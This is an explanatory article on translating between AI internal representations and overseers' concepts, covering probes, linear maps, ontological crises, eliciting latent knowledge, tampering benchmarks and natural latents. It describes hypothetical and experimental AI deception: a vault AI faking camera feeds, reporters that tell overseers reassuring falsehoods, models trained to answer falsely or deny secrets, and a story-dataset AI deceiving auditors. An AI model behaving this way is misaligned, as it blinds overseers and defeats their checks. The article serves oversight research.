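# Translating between the internal concepts of AI agents and those of their overseers

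## What does it mean for an AI and its overseer to have different concepts?

An AI system that learns from data forms its own internal variables for describing the world. An overseer is a person, or another AI model, that judges, monitors or corrects such a system, and ordinary training does not require the system's variables to match the overseer's concepts. Computer scientists call the variables and categories in which a system represents the world its ontology. When the system and its overseer have different ontologies, the overseer needs a way to translate between them before it can check what the system has represented or give it a goal. Two AI systems that have to work together can face the same difficulty.

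### How a network represents its input

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input position, which in a language model is a word or part of a word. In Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, an activation has 5,376 numbers. The system's representation is the meaningful pattern in how its activations vary over many inputs, since one of these numbers alone usually means little.

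Some of what a network represents doesn't appear in its input. Just as a doctor who sees a fever and a cough may infer an infection, a network can use an unobserved quantity, called a latent variable, to account for its input. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reviews, many such concepts, such as sentiment and truthfulness, correspond to directions, or vectors, in the space of activations. Moving an activation along a concept's direction makes the concept more or less present. The hypothesis has good support for many concepts, but it may not hold for every concept, layer or model.

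Researchers use directions for probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations, typically by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a typical steering method. The experimenters gave Gemma the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept word, recorded the activation at the last position, and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. They then multiplied the difference, usually by four, and added it to the activations at layer 37.

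The direction in a model's activations that best detects a concept may be a poor one for steering the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three language models. The range began with the plain difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, and directions further along it took increasing account of how widely activations scatter within each group. The best probes ranked a random example of the concept above a random counterexample 96–98% of the time. For truthfulness, however, steering along the best probe moved the models' answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the plain difference, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. A probe can rely on anything that varies with the concept, including things that have little influence on what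 the model does.

### Fitting a map between two models

Separately trained networks generally produce different activations (lists of internal numbers) for the same input, and the lists often differ in length. The simplest way to translate between them is a linear map, which uses a matrix, usually with a constant offset, to estimate one model's activations from another's. Suppose two toy models each represent an object with two numbers. Model A uses its first number for size and its second for temperature, while Model B's numbers each mix size and temperature.

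| Input | Model A | Model B | Map's estimate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| small, cold object | (0, 0) | (0.1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| small, hot object | (0, 1) | (0.9, 2) | (1, 2) |
| large, cold object | (1, 0) | (0.9, 4) | (1, 4) |
| large, hot object | (1, 1) | (2.1, 3) | (2, 3) |

We fit the map by choosing the matrix and offset that minimize the sum of squared errors. If A's numbers are a₁ and a₂, the best map here estimates B's first number as a₁ + a₂ and its second as 3 + a₁ − a₂. The matrix therefore has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the offset is (0, 3). The estimates of B's first number are off by 0.1 in each of the four cases and those of the second are exact, so the squared errors add up to 0.04.

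R-squared compares this error with the error from guessing B's average activation, here (1, 3), for every input. That guess has a total squared error of 4.04, so R-squared is 1 − 0.04/4.04, or about 0.99. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the map does no better than guessing the average.

Despite its name, R-squared can be negative, because a map can predict worse than the average does on inputs outside the data used to produce it. Suppose that two pieces of music give activations of (2, 1) and (1, 2) in Model A. The map estimates (3, 4) and (3, 2) for Model B, but B's real activations are (3, 2) and (3, 4). The map's squared errors sum to 8. Guessing the average of B's real activations, (3, 3), for both pieces would give a sum of only 2, so R-squared is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

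Real maps show the same weakness. Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs on 12,800 neutral texts with ridge regression, a version of the procedure above that discourages large matrix entries. R-squared was 0.48–0.70 on neutral texts held back from the fitting, but only 0.13–0.47 on the texts for the concepts under study. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted maps between all pairs of 11 language models, using questions from one subject area at a time. These maps had an average R-squared of 0.48 on new questions from the same area and −1.94 on the other eight areas. A single map fitted on all nine areas reached 0.47, so a good linear map existed for all the areas together, but fitting on one area did not find it.

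A negative R-squared can also result from a difference in scale rather than a missing correspondence. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested probes built on images in one visual style on images in another. The probes' readings correlated with the true values at 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other, but R-squared was as low as −58.8 because the two styles produced features of different scale. After a simple rescaling, R-squared rose to 0.16 and 0.31.

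### Three kinds of mismatch

The toy models above differ only in their coordinates. Both distinguish size from temperature, and A's two numbers can be recovered almost exactly from B's. For example, size is almost exactly half of b₁ + b₂ − 3. A linear map can correct this kind of mismatch, and a nonlinear map can correct more complicated versions.

Two systems may also draw the boundaries of their concepts in different places. *Ontological Mediation* (Campbell, Chalupsky and Shapiro, 1995) describes two agents in a small imaginary world of apples, tomatoes and cucumbers. The first agent classifies tomatoes as fruits, and the second classifies them as vegetables. The first agent has no single term for what the second means by "vegetable", but the compound "vegetable or tomato" is an exact translation. A translator that used only the nearest single term, "vegetable", would wrongly exclude tomatoes.

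The hardest case is a concept that one side lacks altogether. Someone who thinks atoms are indivisible cannot describe how many neutrons a nucleus contains, even by rearranging the terms they already have. The translator has to teach the concept or accept an approximation that loses some of the meaning.

### From mediators to ontology identification

Researchers met these problems early on in programs with hand-written vocabularies. One response was to make every program use the same vocabulary, but this would have excluded existing programs. Campbell and colleagues instead proposed an ontological mediator, an agent that sits between two others, asks about unfamiliar terms and rewrites their messages.

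Campbell and Shapiro later tested the idea in *Algorithms for Ontological Mediation*, using 57 pairs of British and American words such as "lift" and "elevator". When the listener did not know a word, the mediator asked the speaker for related terms (broader, narrower, part or whole) until it found some that the listener knew. Starting from those terms, it searched the listener's vocabulary for words that the speaker did not know. At its best, it found the right word for 70% of the pairs with a British speaker and 74% with an American one. This was an easy test, since both agents used the same database of concepts and differed only in the words they could use. The method also works only if the words known to both agents mean the same thing to both. An overseer cannot start from that assumption with a neural network, because its internal variables have no words attached.

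A mismatch can also arise inside a single agent when it replaces its model of the world with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal refers to states of the old ontology and may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc proposed a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If U scores the old states, a new state's score is the expected value of U under that distribution. De Blanc chose φ and a second function in the opposite direction so that each model could simulate the other. Translating a state, taking a step in the other model and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the step directly, and both models should predict similar observations.

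In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five places. The best φ from ten runs of a simple search matched the new corridor's ends to the old ends, its second place to the old second and its fourth to the old third. It divided the middle place almost equally between the two inner places of the old corridor. The translated goal still gave a score of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other place. But the middle place, when translated into the old ontology and back, returned as the middle with a probability of only 0.28, because the four-place corridor has no middle. Whether a translation is good enough thus depends on which concepts the goal uses. De Blanc also described the method as ad hoc and said that it takes too much computation for large ontologies.

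In the best-known illustration, from *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), programmers who know about atoms but not about their parts want an AI to make diamond. They define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the AI's world model. The AI then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool may find no carbon. Every outcome that the AI considers likely now looks equally worthless to it, and its choices depend on the tiny remaining chance that indivisible carbon atoms exist somewhere. The programmers would have wanted it to conclude that a nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom. Soares used the term "ontology identification" for finding the intended concept again in a changed world model.

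Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, separates two difficulties in this story. The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know this but be unable to find diamonds in the AI's internal model. The overseer of a neural network faces the second difficulty even if our understanding of physics never changes. According to the entry, it is likely to appear long before an AI discovers new physics, since a system might find a more efficient way of representing diamonds. A definition of diamond written in terms of indivisible atoms also leaves open whether carbon-14 counts, since it has six protons like ordinary carbon but two more neutrons. Someone has to decide this based on what the programmers wanted diamonds for.

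A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that the problem is an artifact of the example, since few people would write a goal directly into a fixed model of physics. A system that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same mechanism to update the word's meaning when its model of physics changed. This is a strong argument against treating hand-written definitions as the main danger, especially now that language models learn the use of words from data. It helps the overseer less, because the overseer still has to find out whether the learned link between word and thing survived the change. The position paper *Constituting What Counts* describes the current problem in similar terms, saying that people and AI systems each form their own picture of the world and need common ground. It proposes that people specify the lasting objects and machines infer the events that involve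 them.

### Three tests of a translation

A faithful translation preserves what a concept refers to and how the system uses it, including on inputs that weren't used to fit the map between the two systems. Because no single measurement establishes this, researchers check whether the map predicts the other system's activations, whether the other system can act on the translation, and whether the translated statements are true.

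A map that accurately predicts one model's internal states from another's is not necessarily useful. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) describes linear maps between the stored internal states that language models use to produce the next word. Across twelve transfers between smaller and larger models, the maps' R-squared, a measure of how well they predicted those states, had almost no relation to how much of its score the receiving model kept on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion (correlation −0.20). An error in a part of the state that the receiving model relies on does more harm than a larger error elsewhere. Even within one model, a concept that can be read from the internal states may not be usable for changing the model's behavior. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that probes could read five families of factual concepts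 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, but steering at that layer had no effect.

A translation can also be useful but untrue. Suppose an AI's internal variable tracks whether its camera shows a diamond, and the translator renders this as "there is a diamond". The translation will predict the variable well and usually serve the overseer, but it will fail when someone holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens. Checking whether a translation is true requires a source of correct answers that does not depend on the translation, and overseers often lack one for the things they most want to ask about. Even with plenty of evidence, more than one translation might fit, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about human languages.

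We therefore have to sort evidence about translation by which test a map has passed: prediction, use or truth. An AI could instead be trained to answer questions in human terms, but its answers would still have to pass the test of truth.

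## Why is it not enough to train an AI to answer in human terms?

An overseer who cannot read an AI's internal variables could ask it questions and train it to answer them correctly. People can supply the right answers for situations they understand, in the hope that the AI will also answer truthfully in situations they don't. But two ways of answering do equally well in this training. The AI might report what its own model of the world represents as true, or what a person would conclude from the same evidence. The two answers differ only when the evidence is misleading, which is when the overseer most needs the truth.

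### Two models of one world

To make this precise, suppose that a person's model of the world has four parts. S is the set of possible histories, each of which is a sequence of events. P gives each history a probability before the person has observed anything. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O is a function that gives the observation each history would produce. An idealized person who observes ω keeps only the histories that would have produced ω, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and uses the result to answer a question q:

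HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′, but it shares the observations. To answer as we intend, it also needs a correspondence c that turns its histories into the person's:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

In other words, the AI works out in its own terms what happened and then translates its conclusion. For example, c might group small parts into whole objects, or sort plants into the person's categories so that the AI can say how many trees are in a garden. The formula assumes that a suitable c exists, and the theory of natural latents is an attempt to guarantee this under certain conditions.

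Suppose ω is a video of a diamond in a vault and a long list of commands sent to the vault's machinery. The person cannot understand the commands. Before watching the video, they give a probability of 0.98 to the diamond staying put, 0.0199 to a theft that the camera records, and 0.0001 to a theft hidden by a fake picture. The video rules out the recorded theft, which leaves a total probability of 0.9801. Dividing 0.98 by this total makes the person about 99.99% sure that the diamond is there. The AI can understand the commands, and its model gives nearly all the probability to histories in which the commands fake the picture. HumanAnswer is therefore "yes" and IntendedAnswer is "no".

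An AI can compute HumanAnswer without the correspondence c by predicting the observation and then inferring what the person would believe. This amounts to using an indirect map, c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)). If c is complicated and the person's model is simple, training that favours simple functions may produce the indirect map instead of the intended one.

The indirect map does translate some nearly identical events very differently. It translates a theft hidden by a perfect fake into "the diamond is safe", but if the fake has one visible flaw, it translates the theft into "someone stole the diamond". The intended map has no such jump. We might therefore require that making a small change to the AI's history and then translating it gives the same result as translating it first and then making the matching change. But we would have to know which change in the AI's model matches, say, turning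 the camera slightly to the left, and that is hard to learn without relying on the indirect map.

Even the intended translation loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria but the person has no concept of them, the translation leaves them out, and Alice's illness looks like bad luck. An optimistic view is that events people cannot describe matter only through effects they can describe, such as Alice's cough, and the AI can translate those effects. It can do so only if its model predicts far enough ahead to include them.

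### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the best-known version of this problem, usually called ELK. The name refers to the task of getting a model to report information it has but does not show. In the paper's example, an AI operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. A neural network called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, because otherwise it could not predict the video that follows.

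The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A direct translator finds the variables in the predictor that correspond to a human concept. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

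Suppose the question is whether the diamond is in the vault:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Trainer's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In training* | | | | |
| A door shuts the thief out | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond away | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | Hand, tape, photograph | No | No | No |
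| *After training* | | | | |
| A thief secretly replaces the camera's signal, then takes the diamond | Diamond | None available | No | Yes |
| The diamond stays, but a false signal shows a theft | Empty pedestal | None available | Yes | No |

Neither reporter makes a mistake in training, so the training errors give no reason to prefer the direct translator. The third case shows that including some tampering does not help if the trainers can see it. And if a trainer gives a wrong answer, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the direct translator. An AI that relied on the human simulator would also bring back the original problem, because the simulator would give reassuring answers about actions that fool people.

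Developers can get better training answers by having a person plan the tampering and then label the video. This person knows about tricks that other viewers would miss, so a simulation of an ordinary viewer would give wrong answers. But a simulation of an extremely careful viewer, who checks for every trick that a person could invent, would still give the right answers in training. It would fail later if the AI used a trick based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but Christiano and colleagues note that finding an explanation people can follow may take far more computation than training a network that predicts well.

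Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a consistent situation in which it fails. We can therefore learn from their counterexamples which methods lack a guarantee, but little about how often those methods would fail in practice.

### Remedies and counterexamples

If the training answers cannot distinguish the two reporters, we might still tell them apart by how much computation each one needs. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to locate a few concepts. Training could therefore penalize complexity as well as wrong answers.

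The counterexample is a very large predictor. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, but the direct translator may become more complicated as the predictor's ontology becomes less like ours. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 units to describe, and the translator takes 10 units for each level of abstraction between the predictor's variables and human concepts. The translator is simpler than the simulator if there are 50 levels, because it takes 500 units, but more complex if there are 200, because it takes 2,000.

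A penalty on computation looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene, while the direct translator can reuse computation that the predictor has already done. But if the training scenes are easy for people to interpret, reproducing that reasoning takes little computation, and a direct translator that has to read a huge number of variables could need more. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a cleverly chosen set of difficult scenes would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

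They also considered penalizing reporters that wait for the later stages of the predictor's computation, since the predicted video comes last. But a thief might disable the camera before stealing the diamond. Once the camera fails, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although whether it will be stolen is still undetermined. A reporter that answers "safe" when either the diamond is safe or people will think so can therefore finish earlier than an honest one.

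Another idea is to route the AI's reasoning through human concepts. During training, the AI has to do part of its prediction inside a simulation of a person's world model. An encoder writes the AI's partial results into the simulated person's beliefs, the simulated person reasons for a while, and a decoder passes the conclusions back to the AI. A poor translation would waste that reasoning and make the predictions worse, so training for accurate prediction would also reward good translation. The reporter then reads its answers from the simulated person's beliefs.

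This fails if the encoder helps the simulated person with something other than an honest translation. For example, it could supply pictures from imaginary extra cameras all around the vault. The pictures would help with prediction and lead to correct answers throughout training, but a sufficiently thorough deception would make them misleading too. When the report came out in 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method could solve ELK in the worst case.

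### Could an honest translation still be wrong?

An objection from mathematical logic casts doubt on our assumption so far that a reporter which really translates the predictor's variables would be good enough. We can think of a translator as a dictionary that links words to variables in the predictor, and of training as a search for a dictionary that makes the trainers' answers true. There may be many such dictionaries. For example, if the predictor has a variable for whether a person would find the scene reassuring, a dictionary could link "the diamond is in the vault" to that variable and still make every training answer in the table above true.

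The translator also does not need to find an existing variable of this kind. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. A translator could in principle work out what people would say and then build a dictionary to match. Its answers would always be consistent with that dictionary, but they would be no more reliable than a human simulator's.

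More training questions and a preference for simple dictionaries would eliminate many accidental matches, but not necessarily one that follows human judgement. A better reply is that the dictionary has to respect what the variables do. According to Christiano and colleagues, one sign that an AI knows a fact is that some feature of its computation correlates with the fact and improves its performance because of that correlation. A dictionary made up to fit the answers would generally fail this test. To apply the test, we could train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the predictor's internal workings, instead of people who only watch the video. The experts could also follow each variable from early in training, when the network is simpler. The reporter would still copy the experts' systematic mistakes, and the plan works only if they can interpret the network.

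The right dictionary can also hide a distinction that matters. In 1763 people did not know that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a process had turned a lump of jadeite into nephrite, the honest answer to "Is the jade still there?" would have been "yes", even if only jadeite had the properties its owner valued. A more useful reporter would have added that the answer depended on a distinction the owner did not know about.

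Another argument is that fully automatic translation would have an implausible consequence. An automated ontology identifier is a method that takes correct yes-or-no answers for a set of easy cases and produces a reporter with two guarantees: it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. We could add that new case to the easy set, run the method again and repeat. If the guarantees held every time, a small collection of plain factual answers would eventually settle every case.

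Some of those cases seem to depend on human values. If a surgeon somehow turned a dog into its mirror image, the dog would look healthy but would starve, because it could not digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. It is hard to see how the method could learn from answers about easy cases that mirror-imaging matters for dogs but not for diamonds.

The argument does not prove impossibility. Critics can reasonably reply that a reporter can label a case as ambiguous, and that the overseer can restrict the AI to plans with clear answers. The repeated process would then stop where the clear cases end. This would still be enough for the vault example, since a stolen diamond is a clear case even when no one can see the theft.

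### Learning from a mistaken evaluator

An overseer may rate the AI's behaviour instead of answering questions, but mistaken beliefs distort these ratings too. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) asked when we can recover an evaluator's real goal if we know what the evaluator believed about each thing they rated.

They describe each possible behaviour by the strengths of certain features, λ, and each thing the evaluator sees by the strengths the evaluator believes it has, ε. The evaluator's goal is a list of weights, r, for how much they like or dislike each feature. The true value of a behaviour is λ · r, the sum of each strength times its weight, but the evaluator's rating is ε · r.

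One of their examples concerns an evaluator of computer programs who misses a security vulnerability. To add some numbers, suppose that the evaluator's weights are −5 for vulnerability, −3 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 4 for validity. The table gives the strengths that the evaluator believes each program has:

| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
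| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Program D actually contains a vulnerability, so its true value is −5 + 4 = −1, although the evaluator gave it 4. Suppose we know the beliefs and ratings for A to D but not the weights. From D, we can infer that validity has a weight of 4. We can then infer a weight of −3 for syntax errors from A and 1 for simplicity from B, and C is consistent with both. But the weight for vulnerability could be anything. A weight of +5 fits the ratings as well as −5 does, and an AI that learned +5 would write insecure programs on purpose.

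The evaluator notices a vulnerability in Program E and rates the program −1, which is only possible if a vulnerability has a weight of −5. We can then work out that D is worth −1, even though the evaluator still misreads it. A mistaken rating therefore does no harm here as long as we know what the mistake was and the evaluator recognizes the same feature in another program.

In general, the ratings determine the goal if any two sets of weights that produce the same ratings also give every possible behaviour the same true value. If d is the difference between two such sets, then ε · d = 0 for everything the evaluator rated, and we need λ · d = 0 for every behaviour. With programs A to D, the weights of +5 and −5 differ by d = (10, 0, 0, 0). Switching between them leaves all four ratings unchanged but changes the true value of D by 10. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the goal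 if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed they saw.

An evaluator who lacks the concept of a vulnerability will always have a zero in the first column, so no number of further ratings will reveal the weight of that concept. Outside knowledge can sometimes fill the gap. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories with four relevant features. Four suitable stories are enough to find the child's weights, or three if we already know that the weight for scariness is exactly the opposite of the weight for moral lessons.

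In practice no one has a complete list of an evaluator's concepts and beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can replace this list if two conditions hold. A linear map must convert both the true and the believed strengths of these features into those of the evaluator's features, and the ratings must determine the goal in the richer set. They suggest using a capable language model's activations for the true strengths, and the same model's activations when it is instructed to think like a typical human evaluator for the believed strengths. We would then train a probe to predict the ratings from the believed strengths and apply it to the true ones.

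Lang and Forré have not tested this plan and call matching beliefs its most speculative part. A model that answers like a mistaken person may still represent the truth in its activations. That would spoil the plan but help anyone trying to elicit the truth.

### Early experiments on false answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether the truth remains readable inside language models that give false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, for example, a sum counts as true if the first digit of the answer is one too high, as in 21 + 34 = 65.

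The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name, where the model gives the correct answer. A probe could therefore learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's answer, just as training in the vault could produce either reporter. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name. In the hardest version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

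The most successful probes compared the activations after a true answer with those after a false one. They ranked a random true statement above a random false one 79% of the time, compared with 53% for a probe that followed Bob's errors and 87% for one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions. The best method therefore closed about 75% of the gap between those two, and 89% when the questions did not also become harder.

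These probes passed a test against the right answers, which the experimenters knew. They worked best in the middle layers, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues avoided this by choosing the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. They could find that layer using only Alice's questions.

Looking for consistency worked less well. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, needs almost no labelled answers because it looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It closed 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted on all the questions, including Bob's. This is not very surprising, because many properties besides truth can satisfy a consistency condition.

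Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that does not translate anything. It learned how a set of probes normally behaves on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual patterns. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, it rated Bob's as more unusual 95% of the time. An overseer could use such an alarm to decide which answers to distrust, but not to find the correct ones.

The results are encouraging for ELK, but they come from a favourable case. People have words for everything the probes detected, and the models had learned Bob's errors in a brief round of fine-tuning. In most cases, the researchers changed the weights only through a small add-on. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the best method closed 69% of the gap rather than 76%. The truth might be harder to find in a model whose whole training rewarded pleasing its evaluators.

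Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested a setup closer to the vault itself. They wrote short programs in which a list called the vault contains a diamond, a robber and a protector take turns changing the list, and three checks return the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents. In one program, the protector overwrites the functions behind the shine and printed contents checks, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness. All three checks still indicate that the diamond is in the vault.

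A small model learned to predict the results of the checks. The researchers gave it 5,000 simple programs in which the checks were always right and 20,000 others, 10% of which had fooled all three checks. The task was to separate real diamonds from fake ones without correct labels for the 20,000. One successful method trained a probe to recognize programs in which the checks disagreed, since disagreement is a sign of interference, and then applied the probe to programs in which all the checks reported a diamond. On this dataset, four methods did better than simple fine-tuning.

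The other datasets were harder. One consisted of stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors instead. The probe for interference did best on these but was far from perfect, and some simple methods did worse than chance. In another, the models had to tell correct functions from incorrect ones that happened to pass their tests, and no method made much progress. The model for this task was bad even at predicting the test results, so it may have had little knowledge to elicit.

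### Models that keep secrets

More recent experiments train models to conceal something specific. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompts nor the training data, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One of their methods, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into a next-word prediction, as if they came from the final layer.

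In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, many of the same researchers compared methods of this kind (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025). They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then measured whether each method helped a second language model, acting as auditor, to guess the secret. In all three settings, the best methods involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue it, which often revealed the secret without any use of the model's activations.

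This is good news for an overseer whose model hides something that has a name. We learn less from it about ontology mismatch, because a gender or a single word is already a human concept. A model finishing a sentence also tends to produce the kind of text people write, so for an event that no person would notice, its continuation might match what a human simulator would output.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, instead of using a separate network to turn activations into text. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, but it is still a reporter and still needs a source of answers to train on.

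*MechELK* (2026) first locates activations that seem to carry knowledge, then intervenes on them to separate real knowledge from accidental correlation, and finally steers the model to express that knowledge. The second step matters most for the objection from logic, because it tests what the activations do as well as what they correlate with. The method identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. An overseer who did not already know the answers would still need some way to recognize the cases it missed.

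## When is a faithful translation guaranteed to exist?

In the vault example, the intended answer relies on a correspondence between the AI's model of the world and a person's. Philosophers questioned whether there is a single right correspondence long before neural networks existed. More recently, researchers have proved that two models that meet certain strict conditions must share a concept, apart from a change of labels. Most real systems meet these conditions only roughly or not at all.

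### Quine's problem

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist visiting a people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might instead mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since these are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at some of its parts. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but this requires knowing which of the speakers' expressions means "same". A linguist who translates that expression as "part of the same animal as" can keep the translation "rabbit part" and expect the same answers.

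Quine later gave a general recipe for rival translations. It uses what he called a proxy function, which assigns each object its own stand-in, shared with no other object. For example, a rabbit's stand-in might be the whole universe apart from that rabbit. We then reinterpret every predicate to match, so that "is white" becomes "is the universe apart from something white". Every sentence, including "this rabbit is white", is true on the new reading exactly when it was true on the old one. We therefore can't tell which reading is right from anything speakers say or agree to, and Quine thought that there is no fact of the matter.

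Donald Davidson replied that an interpreter has to make sense of a whole language at once, and can do so only by assuming that most of what its speakers believe is true. Without this assumption, which he called the principle of charity, the interpreter could explain any puzzling sentence by either an unusual meaning or an unusual belief. Davidson accepted that some rival translations would remain, but thought them as harmless as the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same temperature.

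The principle of charity is risky for an overseer because it favors a translation in which the AI agrees with us that the diamond is safe over one in which it represents a theft that we cannot see. The overseer can record the AI's activations, which is evidence that Quine's linguist lacked, but must interpret those too. It would be better to know when all the rival translations must agree on everything that matters.

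### Two conditions on a concept

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X and Y, such as two photographs of one room. Alice uses a latent variable Λ to explain what the observations have in common, and Bob uses a different latent variable, M. The paper shows when Alice can be certain that, whichever variable Bob chose, Λ is a function of M, so that anyone who knew Bob's variable could work out Alice's.

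The theorem assumes that the agents agree on the observations, giving the same probability to every combination of X and Y. It also assumes that each agent's latent is a mediator, which means that it fully explains the connection between the observations. Once we know the value of a mediator, X tells us nothing more about Y. For Bob's latent, this means:

P(X, Y | M) = P(X | M) · P(Y | M)

If we roll a weighted die many times, its weighting is a mediator, because once we know the weighting, the earlier rolls don't help us predict the later ones.

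Alice's latent must also be redundant, meaning that we can work it out from either observation alone, so there are functions f and g for which Λ = f(X) = g(Y). For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that is both redundant and a mediator a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion are almost no help in predicting those in a distant one.

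They prove that any mediator determines any redundant variable. To see why, suppose we fix M at one value. X and Y are now independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are too. But f(X) and g(Y) must always be equal, since both are Λ. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. If f(X) could be either red or blue, it would sometimes be red while g(Y) was blue. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of Λ, so Λ is a function of M.

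The two conditions are therefore sufficient. They are also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediator Bob might use. Bob could use the observation X, which is a mediator because someone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from seeing X again. He could also use Y, for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X alone and also of Y alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other, so they carry the same information under different labels.

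The theorem also tolerates small errors. The entropy H(Λ | M) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about Λ on average once we know M. It is 1 for a fair coin toss about which M tells us nothing, and 0 if M determines Λ. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y. Then:

H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X; Y | M) + H(Λ | X) + H(Λ | Y)

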